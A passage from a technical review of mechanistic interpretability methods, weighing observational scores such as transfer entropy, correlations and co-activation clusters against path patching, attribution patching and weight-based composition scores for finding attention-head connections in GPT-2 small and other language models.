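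Janzing and colleagues solve the problem by drawing A's replacement independently of C. They compare this to redistributing a vaccine. Older people may be more likely to request it and less likely to benefit, so age distorts a comparison of people who chose the vaccine with people who didn't. Assigning the same number of doses at random breaks the link between wanting the vaccine and getting it. The strength of a connection is the difference this makes to B:

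$$\mathfrak{C}_{A \to B} = \sum_{a,b,c} p(a,b,c) \log_2 \frac{p(b \mid a,c)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\, p(b \mid a',c)}$$

In a deterministic model, A and the full state C determine B, so the numerator is 1. The denominator is the share of replacements that leave B at its original value. The experimenter therefore needs only this share, $s$, for each prompt, and the strength is the average of $-\log_2 s$ over prompts. In the copying and exclusive-or networks, half of the replacements leave B unchanged, so the strength is 1 bit. When A and B are related only through a common input, every replacement leaves B unchanged, so the strength is zero.

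| Network | Score from recordings | Flow, setting A | Flow, setting A and C | Strength, with an independent copy of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common input | 0.51 nats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Only the last column matches the true effects in all three networks. Janzing and colleagues also proved that this strength is the sum of two parts:

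$$\mathfrak{C}_{A \to B} = I(A;B \mid C) + D\big[\,p(B \mid C)\;\|\;p_{\text{cut}}(B \mid C)\,\big]$$

The first part is the conditional score from recordings. The second measures how much B's distribution given C changes when random replacements cut the connection. When C is the full state of a transformer, all of the strength is in the second part, which only an intervention can reveal.

To apply this to heads, the experimenter could record which name head 9.9 attends to most. If, on every prompt, 80% of the replacements for a sender's output left that name unchanged, the connection's strength would be $-\log_2 0.8$, or 0.32 bits. Testing every connection in GPT-2 small with 20 replacements on each of 200 prompts, while holding the other heads at their clean outputs, would take 528,000 passes. This is less than a tenth of the number needed to measure every connection's effect on the answer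 by path patching.

The receiver's value has to fall into a limited number of categories. If it is a vector of exact numbers, almost every replacement will change it, and the strength will be infinite or close to it. Grouping the values avoids this, but then the result depends on how they are grouped. The strengths of separate connections also don't sum to their combined strength. If a receiver takes a majority vote among three identical senders, each connection has a strength of zero, but the three together have a strength of 1 bit. Backup heads can produce the same pattern.

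Random replacements also create combinations that ordinary prompts may never produce. Ay and Polani describe a network in which X and Y copy the same random bit and Z copies X. In a variant, Z copies X only when X and Y agree, and otherwise outputs a random bit. Without intervention, X and Y always agree, so recordings from the two networks look the same. But the flow from X to Z with Y set is 1 bit in the original and 0.31 bits in the variant. Both values are correct, but they depend partly on what Z does when X and Y disagree, which never happens in normal use.

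Finding out whether the effect reaches the answer still requires the last pass of path patching.

### What a causal claim should disclose

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions that would measure it, and the explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. Path patching can establish a connection's average effect on the tested prompts, but not that the connection is the only route or that the effect will occur on other kinds of prompt. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. The count depends on how literally readers take words like "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

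Some researchers regard a claim about a single prompt, such as "without this connection, the answer would have been different", as harder to support than a claim about an average. In a deterministic model, the experimenter can test such a claim by running the same prompt without the connection. But the result depends on which other components are held fixed, so the experimenter has to state which ones were.

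Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose five requirements for papers:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal
- name the method that is supposed to establish it
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
- test each main assumption, or say what finding would count against it
- explain how the conclusions change if an assumption is false

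They list three assumptions behind activation patching: the chosen components account for all causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits, and the measure of success reflects the behaviour being studied. The first matters only for claims about a complete circuit, not for a claim that one head affects another. The second is a concern in GPT-2 small because it has backup heads, and an experimenter can test it by holding later heads at their clean outputs.

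Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section on assumptions, although six discussed some of their assumptions. Their audit of another 30 papers adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section could not appear. Lin and Liu accept that authors might fill a compulsory section with boilerplate. Requiring authors to name a finding that would count against each assumption makes boilerplate harder to write.

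Disclosure is more convincing if the researcher commits to a prediction before running the test. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a sequence called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The researcher registers a prediction and tests it on new models, intervenes with controls and with changes of different sizes, and then tests the claim under new conditions without adjusting any settings. In a trial on small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet thresholds set in advance. For attention heads, the registered prediction could be the shortlist, with the expected sign of each effect. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) recommends using a pilot to predict the resources a test will need, so that researchers can register the planned amount along with the claim.

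The claim should also name the trained model, since another training run might produce different heads. *FlyHack* (2026) makes a similar recommendation after finding that circuits in a model of vision varied between trained versions. For the connection from head 7.9 to the query of head 9.9, with invented numbers, a full statement could read:

> In GPT-2 small, we replaced the output of head 7.9 with its output on prompts containing three unrelated names. We kept other heads at their clean outputs up to head 9.9, let feed-forward networks change, and passed on the effect only through 9.9's query at the final token. The logit difference fell by 0.7 on average (95% interval 0.6 to 0.8, corrected for 1,600 tests) on 500 prompt pairs from five templates that we had not used for scoring, though it rose on 8% of pairs. We assume that the altered query resembles those on ordinary prompts, and would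 withdraw the claim if a more natural replacement had no effect. The test does not distinguish a signal that 9.9 reads directly from one that feed-forward networks transform first, or rule out other connections that could do the same job.

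## How well observational scores have predicted the results of interventions

A shortlist made from recordings is useful only if its connections are more likely than others to show an effect when patched. This is simple to check in principle, by scoring a set of connections, path patching the same connections and comparing the results. A literature search found no study that has done this for attention heads with transfer entropy or Granger causality. The compute required doesn't explain the gap, at least for a model as small as GPT-2 small.

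The A07 recipe from Mechanistic Validity comes closest. Mechanistic Validity recommends comparing the recipe's graph of high-scoring connections with a circuit found by intervention, but reports no results. It also recommends a poor measure for the comparison, the structural Hamming distance, which is the number of connections that have to be added or removed to turn one graph into the other. In the invented example above, 285 of the 28,512 connections were real, and the shortlist contained 171 of those and 1,411 others. Correcting the shortlist would mean removing the 1,411 and adding the 114 real connections it missed, a distance of 1,525. An empty graph has a distance of only 285, so it would score better than the shortlist, even though real connections are 11 times as common on the shortlist as in the model as a whole. Comparing the shortlist with random connections between the same layers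 avoids this problem.

The existing evidence is indirect. Researchers have removed groups of heads that are active together, compared correlations with a published circuit, and intervened on neurons and learned features. Most of these experiments test whether a group of components matters to the model's output. Few test the direction of information flow, and none uses path patching on a connection between two heads.

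### Removing heads that are active together

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, ran the most relevant experiment. It used two ordinary ("dense") models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, and one mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many alternative feed-forward networks, 64 in this case, and a router picks which of them process each token. The procedure had five steps:

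1. Run the model on 2,000 texts and record each head's largest attention weight at one position in each text.
2. Mark the head as "on" for texts where this weight is above the head's own median, and "off" for the rest.
3. Use logistic regression to predict each head's state from the states of all the other heads.
4. Group heads that have large coefficients for one another, and choose one group.
5. Set the outputs of that group to zero, and compare the damage with that from removing five random sets of the same size.

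The coefficients in step 3 resemble conditional scores, because each one measures what a head adds to the prediction once all the others are known. But they have no direction, because later heads also help to predict earlier ones and Xu averages the two coefficients for each pair. If a later head responds to two independent earlier heads, conditioning on it can also link those two heads.

Xu used natural text and synthetic sequences in which the model should continue a repeated pattern, as induction heads do. The table shows the change in loss after each removal, so a positive number means the model got worse. The last numeric column shows how far the chosen group's result is from the average of the five random sets, in standard deviations of those five results.

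| Model and text | Heads removed | Chosen group | Random sets | Distance | Xu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 in layer 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.83 | pass |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 in seven layers | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.05 | weak pass |
| OLMo, natural | 10 in layers 0 and 1 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 | pass |
| Pythia, natural | 9 in layers 0 to 3 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 1.95 | pass |
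| OLMoE, natural | 22 in eight layers | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.64 | fail |

In the dense models, removing each of the four groups did more damage than removing any of its five random sets. The third result is the clearest, with the removal of ten heads from the first two layers of OLMo cutting its accuracy on natural text from 27.8% to 10.4%. The 36 standard deviations mainly reflect how similar the five random results were, so they make the effect look stronger than it is. Xu points out that the loss rose less here than in the first test.

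The first test is harder to interpret because OLMo could barely do the task. It predicted the right token in 20 of the 2,000 synthetic texts (1%), and removing the five heads reduced this to 5 texts. Its loss before the removal was 9.5, not far below the 10.8 of a model that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability. The heads clearly affect the output, but we can learn little from this test about how OLMo continues patterns.

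Removing those five heads raised the loss slightly more than removing all 16 heads in layer 0 (1.85 against 1.78). Xu takes this as a sign that the five account for nearly all of the layer's contribution. However, removing five random heads from the other 11 raised the loss by 0.60 on average. Interactions between heads could explain both results, as they do in the IOI task, where removing every head reduces performance less than removing only the circuit.

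### The cluster that failed

On natural text, OLMoE's clusters at first matched known types of head no better than chance. Xu measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a chance match. The index was 0.006 for OLMoE, 0.199 for OLMo and 0.350 for Pythia. OLMoE's score may be low because which heads are active together depends on which experts the router picks, so pooling all the texts blurs the pattern.

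Xu therefore sorted the 2,000 texts into four sets by their routing and clustered the heads separately in each. In one set of 637 texts, the index rose to 0.191. To check that this didn't just come from picking the best of four sets, Xu also divided the texts at random ten times. The best set in each random division averaged 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.035, which puts 0.191 3.05 standard deviations above the average.

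Removing the 22-head cluster found in those 637 texts lowered the loss on them by 0.65. Removing it lowered the loss by 1.25 on the other 1,363 texts, where the cluster should have mattered less. Xu concludes that the cluster is not a circuit and that a statistically real pattern of activity is only a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervention.

The general conclusion is sound, but the score was partly right about this cluster. Removing it changed the loss far more than removing random heads did, but in the direction Xu's criteria rule out. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in the IOI circuit would fail the same criteria, because removing either one helps the model. A score that finds large effects of either sign is still useful for choosing connections to patch.

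The result is also weak evidence that mixture-of-experts models differ from dense ones, and Xu does not claim that they do in general. The failed cluster was large and loosely connected, and only 2 of its 22 heads belonged to a known type. On synthetic text, OLMoE's clusters matched the known types about as well as the dense models' clusters did (0.193), but none of the five removal tests covers that case.

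### How much the random sets can show

If a chosen group were no different from a random set, it would still have one chance in six of doing more damage than all five random sets. The ranking in any single test therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold. The four dense results are stronger together, because four such outcomes would happen by chance about once in 1,300 attempts if the tests were independent. The ten random divisions of the OLMoE texts have a similar limit. None of them reached the real value, but ten shuffles can't give a significance level below one in eleven. The 3.05 standard deviations imply a much smaller probability only if the values follow a bell curve.

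Which layers the random heads come from also matters. In the two synthetic tests, Xu drew them from the same layers as the chosen group. For natural text, Xu says only that the random sets were the same size. If they were drawn from all 256 heads in OLMo, a set of ten would include few heads from the first two layers on average, whereas all ten chosen heads were in those layers. Every later layer depends on the output of earlier ones, so removing any ten early heads might do more damage than removing ten from across the model. The strongest result in the study may therefore be partly an effect of depth.

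Matching by layer caused a different problem in the synthetic test on Pythia. The seven layers have 56 heads, and 25 were in the chosen group, which left 31 for the random sets. Any two random sets of 25 therefore shared at least 19 heads, so the five sets were far from independent samples.

Known head types also influenced which groups Xu tested. Before clustering, Xu labelled heads by where they attend, such as the first token, the previous token or their own position. The clustering didn't use these labels, but Xu chose the number of clusters that best matched them and then favoured clusters whose labelled heads were all of one type. A researcher who knows which heads have a distinctive attention pattern may already know which ones matter, so the labels could account for some of the success.

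The labels probably influenced some clusters more than others. All five heads in OLMo's layer 0 cluster had the same label. In the Pythia cluster from natural text, only one of the nine heads had a recognised type, so the labels can't have had much effect on which heads were grouped there, though they still affected the number of clusters. Comparing each cluster with random heads that have the same labels and come from the same layers would separate the contribution of the co-activity score from that of the labels and layers.

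### A misleading measure of damage

Xu recommends measuring damage mainly by the logit of the correct token. By this measure, the Pythia cluster on natural text has the largest effect in the study. Removing it lowered the logit by 3.00, 52.5 standard deviations below the random sets, but the loss hardly changed. Xu suggests that later layers make up for most of the missing information, which keeps the overall predictions stable.

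There is a simpler explanation. The loss on one text is

$$\text{loss} = \ln \sum_{w} e^{\text{logit}(w)} - \text{logit}(\text{right token})$$

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. If the right token's logit falls by 3.00 on average and the loss rises by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. That term reflects the general level of the logits. Nearly all of the fall was therefore a shift in the general level, and lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logit difference used for IOI avoids this problem.

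Accuracy is better evidence here. It dropped from 27.9% to 21.1%, almost ten standard deviations below the random sets, so the nine heads do seem to matter.

The same formula explains an odd part of the OLMoE result. On the 637 texts, removing the cluster improved the loss even though it lowered the correct token's logit by 1.52, which counts as damage under Xu's criteria. The general level of the logits fell further, by 2.17, so the correct token's average log-probability rose.

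The loss can also be misleading on these texts. Removing random heads lowered it in all three models, although there is little reason to expect this to improve a model. A model that is often confidently wrong can reduce its average loss just by making less confident predictions, and that may be what happened. Anyone repeating the experiment should report how the spread of the predictions changes, as well as the loss and the accuracy.

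### Attention patterns and mutual information

Xu also looked at two other observational scores at earlier stages of training. One was how strongly a head attends to its usual target compared with a random position. The other was the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions a head's output varies along. Xu took heads that have a clear type in the finished model and removed them from earlier versions of that model.

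Both scores could be high for heads whose removal did no harm. After 1 billion tokens of training, Pythia's previous-token heads already attended to the previous token 74 times as strongly as to a random position, and their participation ratio was 32, but removing them reduced the loss and had no clear effect on accuracy. Selecting heads by their attention patterns could also miss important ones. After 2 billion tokens, the OLMo heads that would later attend to the first token showed no preference for it yet, but removing them lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads.

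One score in the study, mutual information between the on/off states of two heads, is from the same family as transfer entropy. In the dense models, clusters based on mutual information matched the known types about twice as well as clusters based on the regression coefficients. Xu didn't remove any of the mutual-information clusters, so it is still unknown whether that score would have predicted the damage better.

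Within the same model, clusters from synthetic text also differed greatly from those from natural text, with an adjusted Rand index of at most 0.15. A shortlist for a particular task should therefore come from recordings of that task.

Nor does a high co-activity score guarantee that removing the heads has the expected effect, as Gong and colleagues found with backup heads.

A much larger version of Xu's experiment with better controls would still test only the importance of a group of heads, not the connections within it. The five heads in the study's tightest cluster were all in layer 0, so they could not pass information to one another.

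### Correlations compared with the IOI circuit

Li and colleagues made no interventions, but they compared their correlations with the IOI circuit, which has 26 heads in seven roles. They used a standard algorithm to divide the heads into communities with strong positive correlations, based on their recordings of GPT-2 small on general text without any IOI prompts. They then checked whether heads with the same role in the circuit, such as the name movers, were in the same community.

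One measure, purity, is the share of the 26 heads that are in the community containing most heads of their role. A second measure, normalised mutual information, runs from 0 (no relation between roles and communities) to 1 (a perfect match).

| | Purity | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Plain correlations | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| After removing the size of the shared input | 0.81 | 0.37 |
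| Roles shuffled among the 26 heads | about 0.66 | about 0.17 |
| Same model with random weights | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The purity figures correspond to 22 or 21 of the 26 heads, compared with about 17 when the roles are shuffled. Purity is also easy to inflate, because a single community containing every head would score a perfect 1. The second measure penalises this and still shows a clear difference. Li and colleagues found all four results for the trained model significant after correcting for the number of tests.

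Depth could account for part of the match. The S-inhibition heads are all in layers 7 and 8, and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. Since heads in the same layer are strongly correlated, communities that followed the layers would also tend to keep roles together. Shuffling roles among all 26 heads breaks the link between role and layer, so it cannot rule out this explanation. The model with random weights cannot rule it out either, because its correlations were almost uniform and gave the algorithm little structure to detect. Li and colleagues would need to compare their result with communities based on depth alone.

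Communities can also match roles well without showing which heads are connected. Heads with the same role do similar things, often in parallel, while the important connections in the IOI circuit run from one role to another. A perfectly scoring grouping would put name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together, although neither can affect the other, and separate them from the S-inhibition heads that affect them both. An analyst who assumed that heads in the same community were connected would test the wrong pairs.

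Li and colleagues do not report whether, in the same recordings, S-inhibition heads and name movers are more strongly correlated than other pairs of heads between the same layers. That comparison would be more useful, because a stronger correlation would be some evidence for using correlations to shortlist pairs of heads.

Their comparison with the weights is closer to a test of individual connections, because it covers only pairs in which one head can influence the other. As in GPT-2 small, the overall agreement was close to zero in Pythia-160M (0.00) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.08). In the first third of the layers, the correlation between the two measures was 0.40 in Pythia-160M and 0.17 in Llama. It fell to −0.07 and 0.01 in the last third, where GPT-2 small had some of its strongest agreement. Even a correlation of 0.40 means that one measure accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other.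 These results give no reason to expect correlations alone to pick out direct connections, although the comparison did not test them against interventions.

### Correlated neurons

A correlation score predicted damage much more clearly in an experiment on smaller units. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treated each entry of a layer's activation vector as a neuron and correlated the neurons across the tokens of a text. They called the neurons with the strongest links to others hubs. Nearly 40 neurons were hubs in every text they examined.

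They then set 1% of the neurons in a middle layer to zero in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the most active neurons lowered it by at least 20%, and removing the hubs lowered it by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest. These percentages are probably relative to the original accuracy, since a fall of 70 percentage points would take even a model that scores 90% down to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

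The comparison with the most active neurons makes this result more convincing than one with random controls alone. A neuron with large values is likely to matter whatever it correlates with, so a correlation score is worth computing only if it identifies important neurons better than activity level does. Xu made no such comparison for the clusters.

Zheng and colleagues also tested removing the neurons with the weakest links, which a shortlist based on scores would discard. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the weakest 10% lowered accuracy by 2.86%, and removing the weakest 25% lowered it by 11.73%. Neurons with low scores therefore mattered much less than hubs, but removing many of them together still had a noticeable effect.

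This is evidence about how important the neurons are, not about whether they influence one another. The neurons that Zheng and colleagues correlated are in the same vector at the same layer, so none of them can act on another. A neuron may have many strong correlations because it carries a signal that is present throughout the text. Removing that signal would do great damage even if the neurons carrying it were not connected.

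### Correlated features across layers

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, linked features in different layers of Gemma 2 2B. Features are directions in the residual stream that an auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out. Many correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers linked two features in adjacent layers if their correlation across the tokens of a prompt was above 0.9. After discarding features active in many unrelated texts, they treated each connected set as one group.

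Deng and colleagues prompted the model for facts such as the capital of China. They tested the groups by switching off the group for China, strengthening the group for Nigeria, and counting how often the model then gave the answer for Nigeria. They did the same for relations, such as switching from "capital" to "language", and for country and relation together. They also used translations and changes to verbs.

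| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These effects are strong for countries and translations. For facts about countries, changing only the most influential feature in each group was less successful, at 83%, 83% and 75%. The other features grouped by correlation therefore contributed to the effect too, although changing more features at once might also have helped. A comparison with groups of the same size chosen without correlations would show how much of the gain came from the correlation score.

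However, the correlations alone did not identify which groups mattered. Each prompt produced several groups, and usually only two or three had much effect on the output. Deng and colleagues found these by removing the groups one by one, then chose or combined groups by hand, with different rules for different tasks. The 96% success rate is therefore for groups chosen using the results of interventions.

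A correlation above 0.9 can also be easy to reach. If two features are active only at the same single token in the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1. Every feature that responds only to the word "China" will therefore link to every such feature in the next layer. The residual stream also carries most of its content forward between layers, so the two features may just be responding to the same signal. The experiments changed whole groups of features and never blocked a single link while leaving its two features in place. They show that the groups matter, but don't test whether one feature in a group affects another.

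### Tests of direction

Granger causality and transfer entropy are meant to improve on correlation mainly by showing the direction of influence. Jonas and Kording checked the inferred direction of individual links in their simulated processor against the chip's known wiring, but not against measurements of how changing one part affected another.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, inferred directed links in language models and also intervened. They trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder to find 12 features that correspond to symptoms of depression or mania, such as guilt and grandiosity. They asked whether activating one of these features activates others, as one symptom can lead to another in people.

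Each model answered the same 30 questions about its mood, confidence and attitudes at each of 50 steps. When it answered a question, it saw only its answers to the other 29 questions from the previous step. Earlier steps could affect it only through those answers, so the series had a real time axis with a delay of exactly one step. Unlike two heads in a single forward pass, two features could each influence the other at the next step, so the direction of influence was not fixed in advance.

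Lee and colleagues artificially strengthened one feature during the first 25 steps, while the model answered the questions related to it, and left the model alone for the last 25. In Qwen3-32B, the model they report in most detail, strengthening a depression feature tended to activate other depression features, and the same was true of mania features. Much of this activity continued after the intervention ended. This is direct evidence that changing one feature affects others, though the effect occurs through the text of the answers.

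They also used a causal search algorithm for time series to draw a network of directed links between features. The algorithm is related to conditional Granger causality because it repeatedly tests whether one feature's previous value helps to predict another feature once other features are known. They ran the search on 1,000 resampled data sets and kept the links that appeared in at least 70% of them. Most of these links joined features of the same diagnosis, which agrees with how activity spread in the experiment.

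This agreement does not test prediction, because the search used data from the 25 steps in which Lee and colleagues were intervening, along with a record of which feature they had strengthened. The network summarises the results of those interventions, so some agreement was almost inevitable. Lee and colleagues also give each link a strength, which they misleadingly call the "average intervention effect". They calculated it by changing an input to a statistical model fitted to the data, not by changing the feature in the language model and measuring the response.

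The search also assumes that no unmeasured variable drives several features at once, which Lee and colleagues call a strong assumption that is often hard to justify. The answers contain much more than 12 features can capture. For example, a gloomy tone could raise both guilt and low self-esteem at the next step without either feature affecting the other.

Lee and colleagues also told the models to answer normally after answers in which either one feature or several related features were active. In the larger models, the instruction suppressed the activity less when several features were active. This result is about the joint effect of a group of features, and no experiment removed an individual link from the network to see whether its target would change.

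Their design would allow the missing test with little extra work. An analyst could take only the runs in which nobody had strengthened a feature, and use them to rank the 132 possible links between different features by transfer entropy or Granger causality. Strengthening each feature in turn for a single step would then show which others change at the next step, before the effect spreads through intermediate features. If the highest-ranked links showed larger effects than the rest, in the predicted direction, the score would have predicted the results of interventions that were not used to calculate it.

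## Other ways to shortlist connections: gradients, weights and decomposed outputs

Even if transfer entropy predicted patching results, it would be worth computing only if it did so better than other scores that take little compute. Those scores have a large advantage because they can use a transformer's weights and activations, all of which are available. Neuroscientists turn to statistics partly because they cannot read a brain's wiring. In a transformer, if head A writes a vector and head B multiplies it by a matrix to form its query, an analyst can do the same multiplication and see what A contributed.

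### Attribution patching

Path patching replaces a sender's output and recomputes the answer. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates the result from a gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes as each number in an activation changes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, give the formula for a connection from A to B:

$$\text{score}(A \to B) = \left(a^{\text{contrast}} - a^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \nabla_{B}\,\text{LD}$$

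The first factor is the change in A's output between the two prompts, and the second is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to B's input in the clean run. Suppose A's output changes by 0.5 in a direction where the gradient is −1.2, and by 0.2 in another where it is 0.5. The score is −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5, an estimate that the connection normally adds half a logit to the right answer's lead. Using the gradient at B's queries, keys or values gives a separate score for each route.

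One backward pass gives the gradients for every receiver, so scoring all the connections on a pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Scoring all 28,512 connections in GPT-2 small on 200 pairs of prompts therefore takes about as much arithmetic as 800 forward passes, compared with 5.7 million for path patching.

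Wang and colleagues' test includes signals that feed-forward networks transform on the way from A to B. Edge attribution patching, the version for connections, instead treats each feed-forward network as a separate component, so it gives such a signal one score from A to the network and another from the network to B.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but patching often makes large ones, so a gradient can misestimate a patch's effect. The error is worst when attention is saturated, meaning one position's score is so far above the rest that a small change in the scores hardly affects the attention weights.

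Suppose a head splits its attention between two names, and the score for "Mary" is 6 higher than the score for "John". "Mary" then gets an attention weight of 0.998. If a patch lowers the score for "Mary" by 8, the weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. The gradient before the patch predicts a drop of only 0.02, which is more than 40 times too small. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score has changed by about $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is 6 for "John" in this example.

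The same paper found that patching a model's whole internal state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, so saturation may matter little for such patches. It matters much more when shortlisting connections, because a sender that acts through a receiver's queries or keys can have an effect only by changing the receiver's attention weights.

Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the gradient at several points between the contrast input and the clean one. In the example, five equal steps in the score would give an estimated drop of 0.78, close to the true 0.88. In practice the steps are equal in the input vectors, not in the score, so the improvement varies. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, but the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of connections.

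*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists cancellation as another known failure. Suppose a change in a name mover's query lowers the logit difference by 2.0, and a later head's response raises it by 1.9. The true effect is −0.1. If the gradient underestimates the 2.0 drop by 10%, the score becomes +0.1, which has the wrong sign.

How often these errors matter depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that "directional" perturbations would have the largest positive effect of any type, but real patching gave a negative effect. For the other types, attribution patching was fairly accurate in early layers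 and increasingly underestimated the effect in later ones.

Researchers have proposed several ways to correct attribution patching's estimates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* adds a second-order term to account for changes in the gradient. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether the errors found by patching a few components exactly can correct the estimates for the rest, after counting the compute used for the exact patching. It also cautions that components chosen using accurate estimates of their separate effects may not work together as a circuit.

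Overestimates do little harm because path patching will test every connection on the shortlist, but underestimates are more serious because connections left off the list go untested. Saturation and cancellation both cause underestimates, so anyone using attribution patching still needs to patch a random sample of the low-scoring connections.

### Accuracy on the IOI heads

Zhang and colleagues used three versions of edge attribution patching to rank all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, then compared the rankings with the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Their measure, average precision, is 1 if the 26 heads fill the top 26 places and about 0.18 for a random order. The three versions scored between 0.86 and 0.89. With integrated gradients, the top ten heads all belonged to the circuit.

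This is much stronger evidence than any available for transfer entropy, but it is about heads rather than individual connections. Zhang and colleagues scored each head by adding up the absolute scores of all its connections, so a head can rank high even if the method gives high scores to the wrong connections. The IOI circuit is also a favourable test case because it has well-matched contrast prompts and a clear right answer.

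All three versions need a contrast prompt of the same length as the original that differs only in the relevant feature. Zhang and colleagues also developed a gradient method that uses paraphrases instead of a contrast prompt. They computed the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights for 100 examples in five wordings each, and looked for directions the examples shared. The method also put ten circuit heads in the top ten, but its average precision was 0.69, mainly because it ranked induction and duplicate-token heads too low. It scores heads and the weight matrices of feed-forward networks, not connections, so it could only narrow the list of senders and receivers.

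### Composition scores from the weights

An analyst can also score a connection without running the model. Elhage and colleagues introduced composition scores, which measure how well the directions a sender writes match those a receiver reads. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) gives one formula for all three routes:

$$\text{composition}(A \to B) = \frac{\lVert M\, W_{OV}^{A} \rVert_F}{\lVert M \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{A} \rVert_F}$$

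Here $W_{OV}^{A} = W_O W_V$ combines the sender's value and output matrices, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix $M$ belongs to the receiver and depends on the route:

- keys: $M = W_Q^\top W_K$
- queries: $M = W_K^\top W_Q$
- values: $M = W_O W_V$

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) shows that the score lies between 0 and 1, but the ends of that range are misleading. In GPT-2 small, two heads with randomly oriented matrices would score about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, instead of zero. If B read exactly the 64 directions that A writes, all with equal strength, the score would be only $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125. A score near 1 requires A to write and B to read almost entirely along a single shared direction. The score also gives more weight to directions that the matrices scale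 up, so one strong direction can outweigh many weak ones.

Composition scores measure what a connection could carry, but not whether the model uses it. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium steer the name movers on IOI prompts but are of little use when the task is to name an object's colour. The composition score is the same for both tasks because it depends only on the weights. A connection with a high score may go unused because the sender never writes the matching direction on the prompts in question, or because the receiver never attends to the position where the sender writes. The score also has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a connection that helps the right answer from one that hurts it.

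Composition scores are better suited to following how connections form. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the key-composition scores between first-layer and second-layer heads during the training of a small language model. In later stages, scores fell between the future induction heads and first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads. This fits the standard account of induction heads.

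### Splitting the stream by size

Some methods combine the weights with activations from a real prompt. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so an analyst can measure each component's share. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, did this by asking how close each term is to the total. For a sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, they define

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\right)$$

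where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the total proximity of all the terms gives each term's importance. If $z_1 = (3, 0)$ and $z_2 = (0, 1)$, the sum is $(3, 1)$, the proximities are 3 and 1, and the importances are 75% and 25%. Starting from the final prediction, the method works down through the layers and keeps every term above a chosen threshold.

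The search needs one forward pass per prompt. Ferrando and Voita report that it took 5 seconds for 50 IOI prompts, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search by patching. The routes consisted largely of heads from the IOI circuit, but also included several heads outside it that were active on nearly every prompt. Subtracting the results for contrast prompts with three different names removed those heads.

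A component that contributes a large share of the stream may not affect a particular receiver. In the example, $z_1$ has an importance of 75% but no effect on a head that reads only the second coordinate. The method also treats attention weights as fixed, so it tracks the content that heads move but not the signals that determine where they attend. It can show that an S-inhibition head contributes to the stream at the final "to", but not that this contribution enters a name mover's query.

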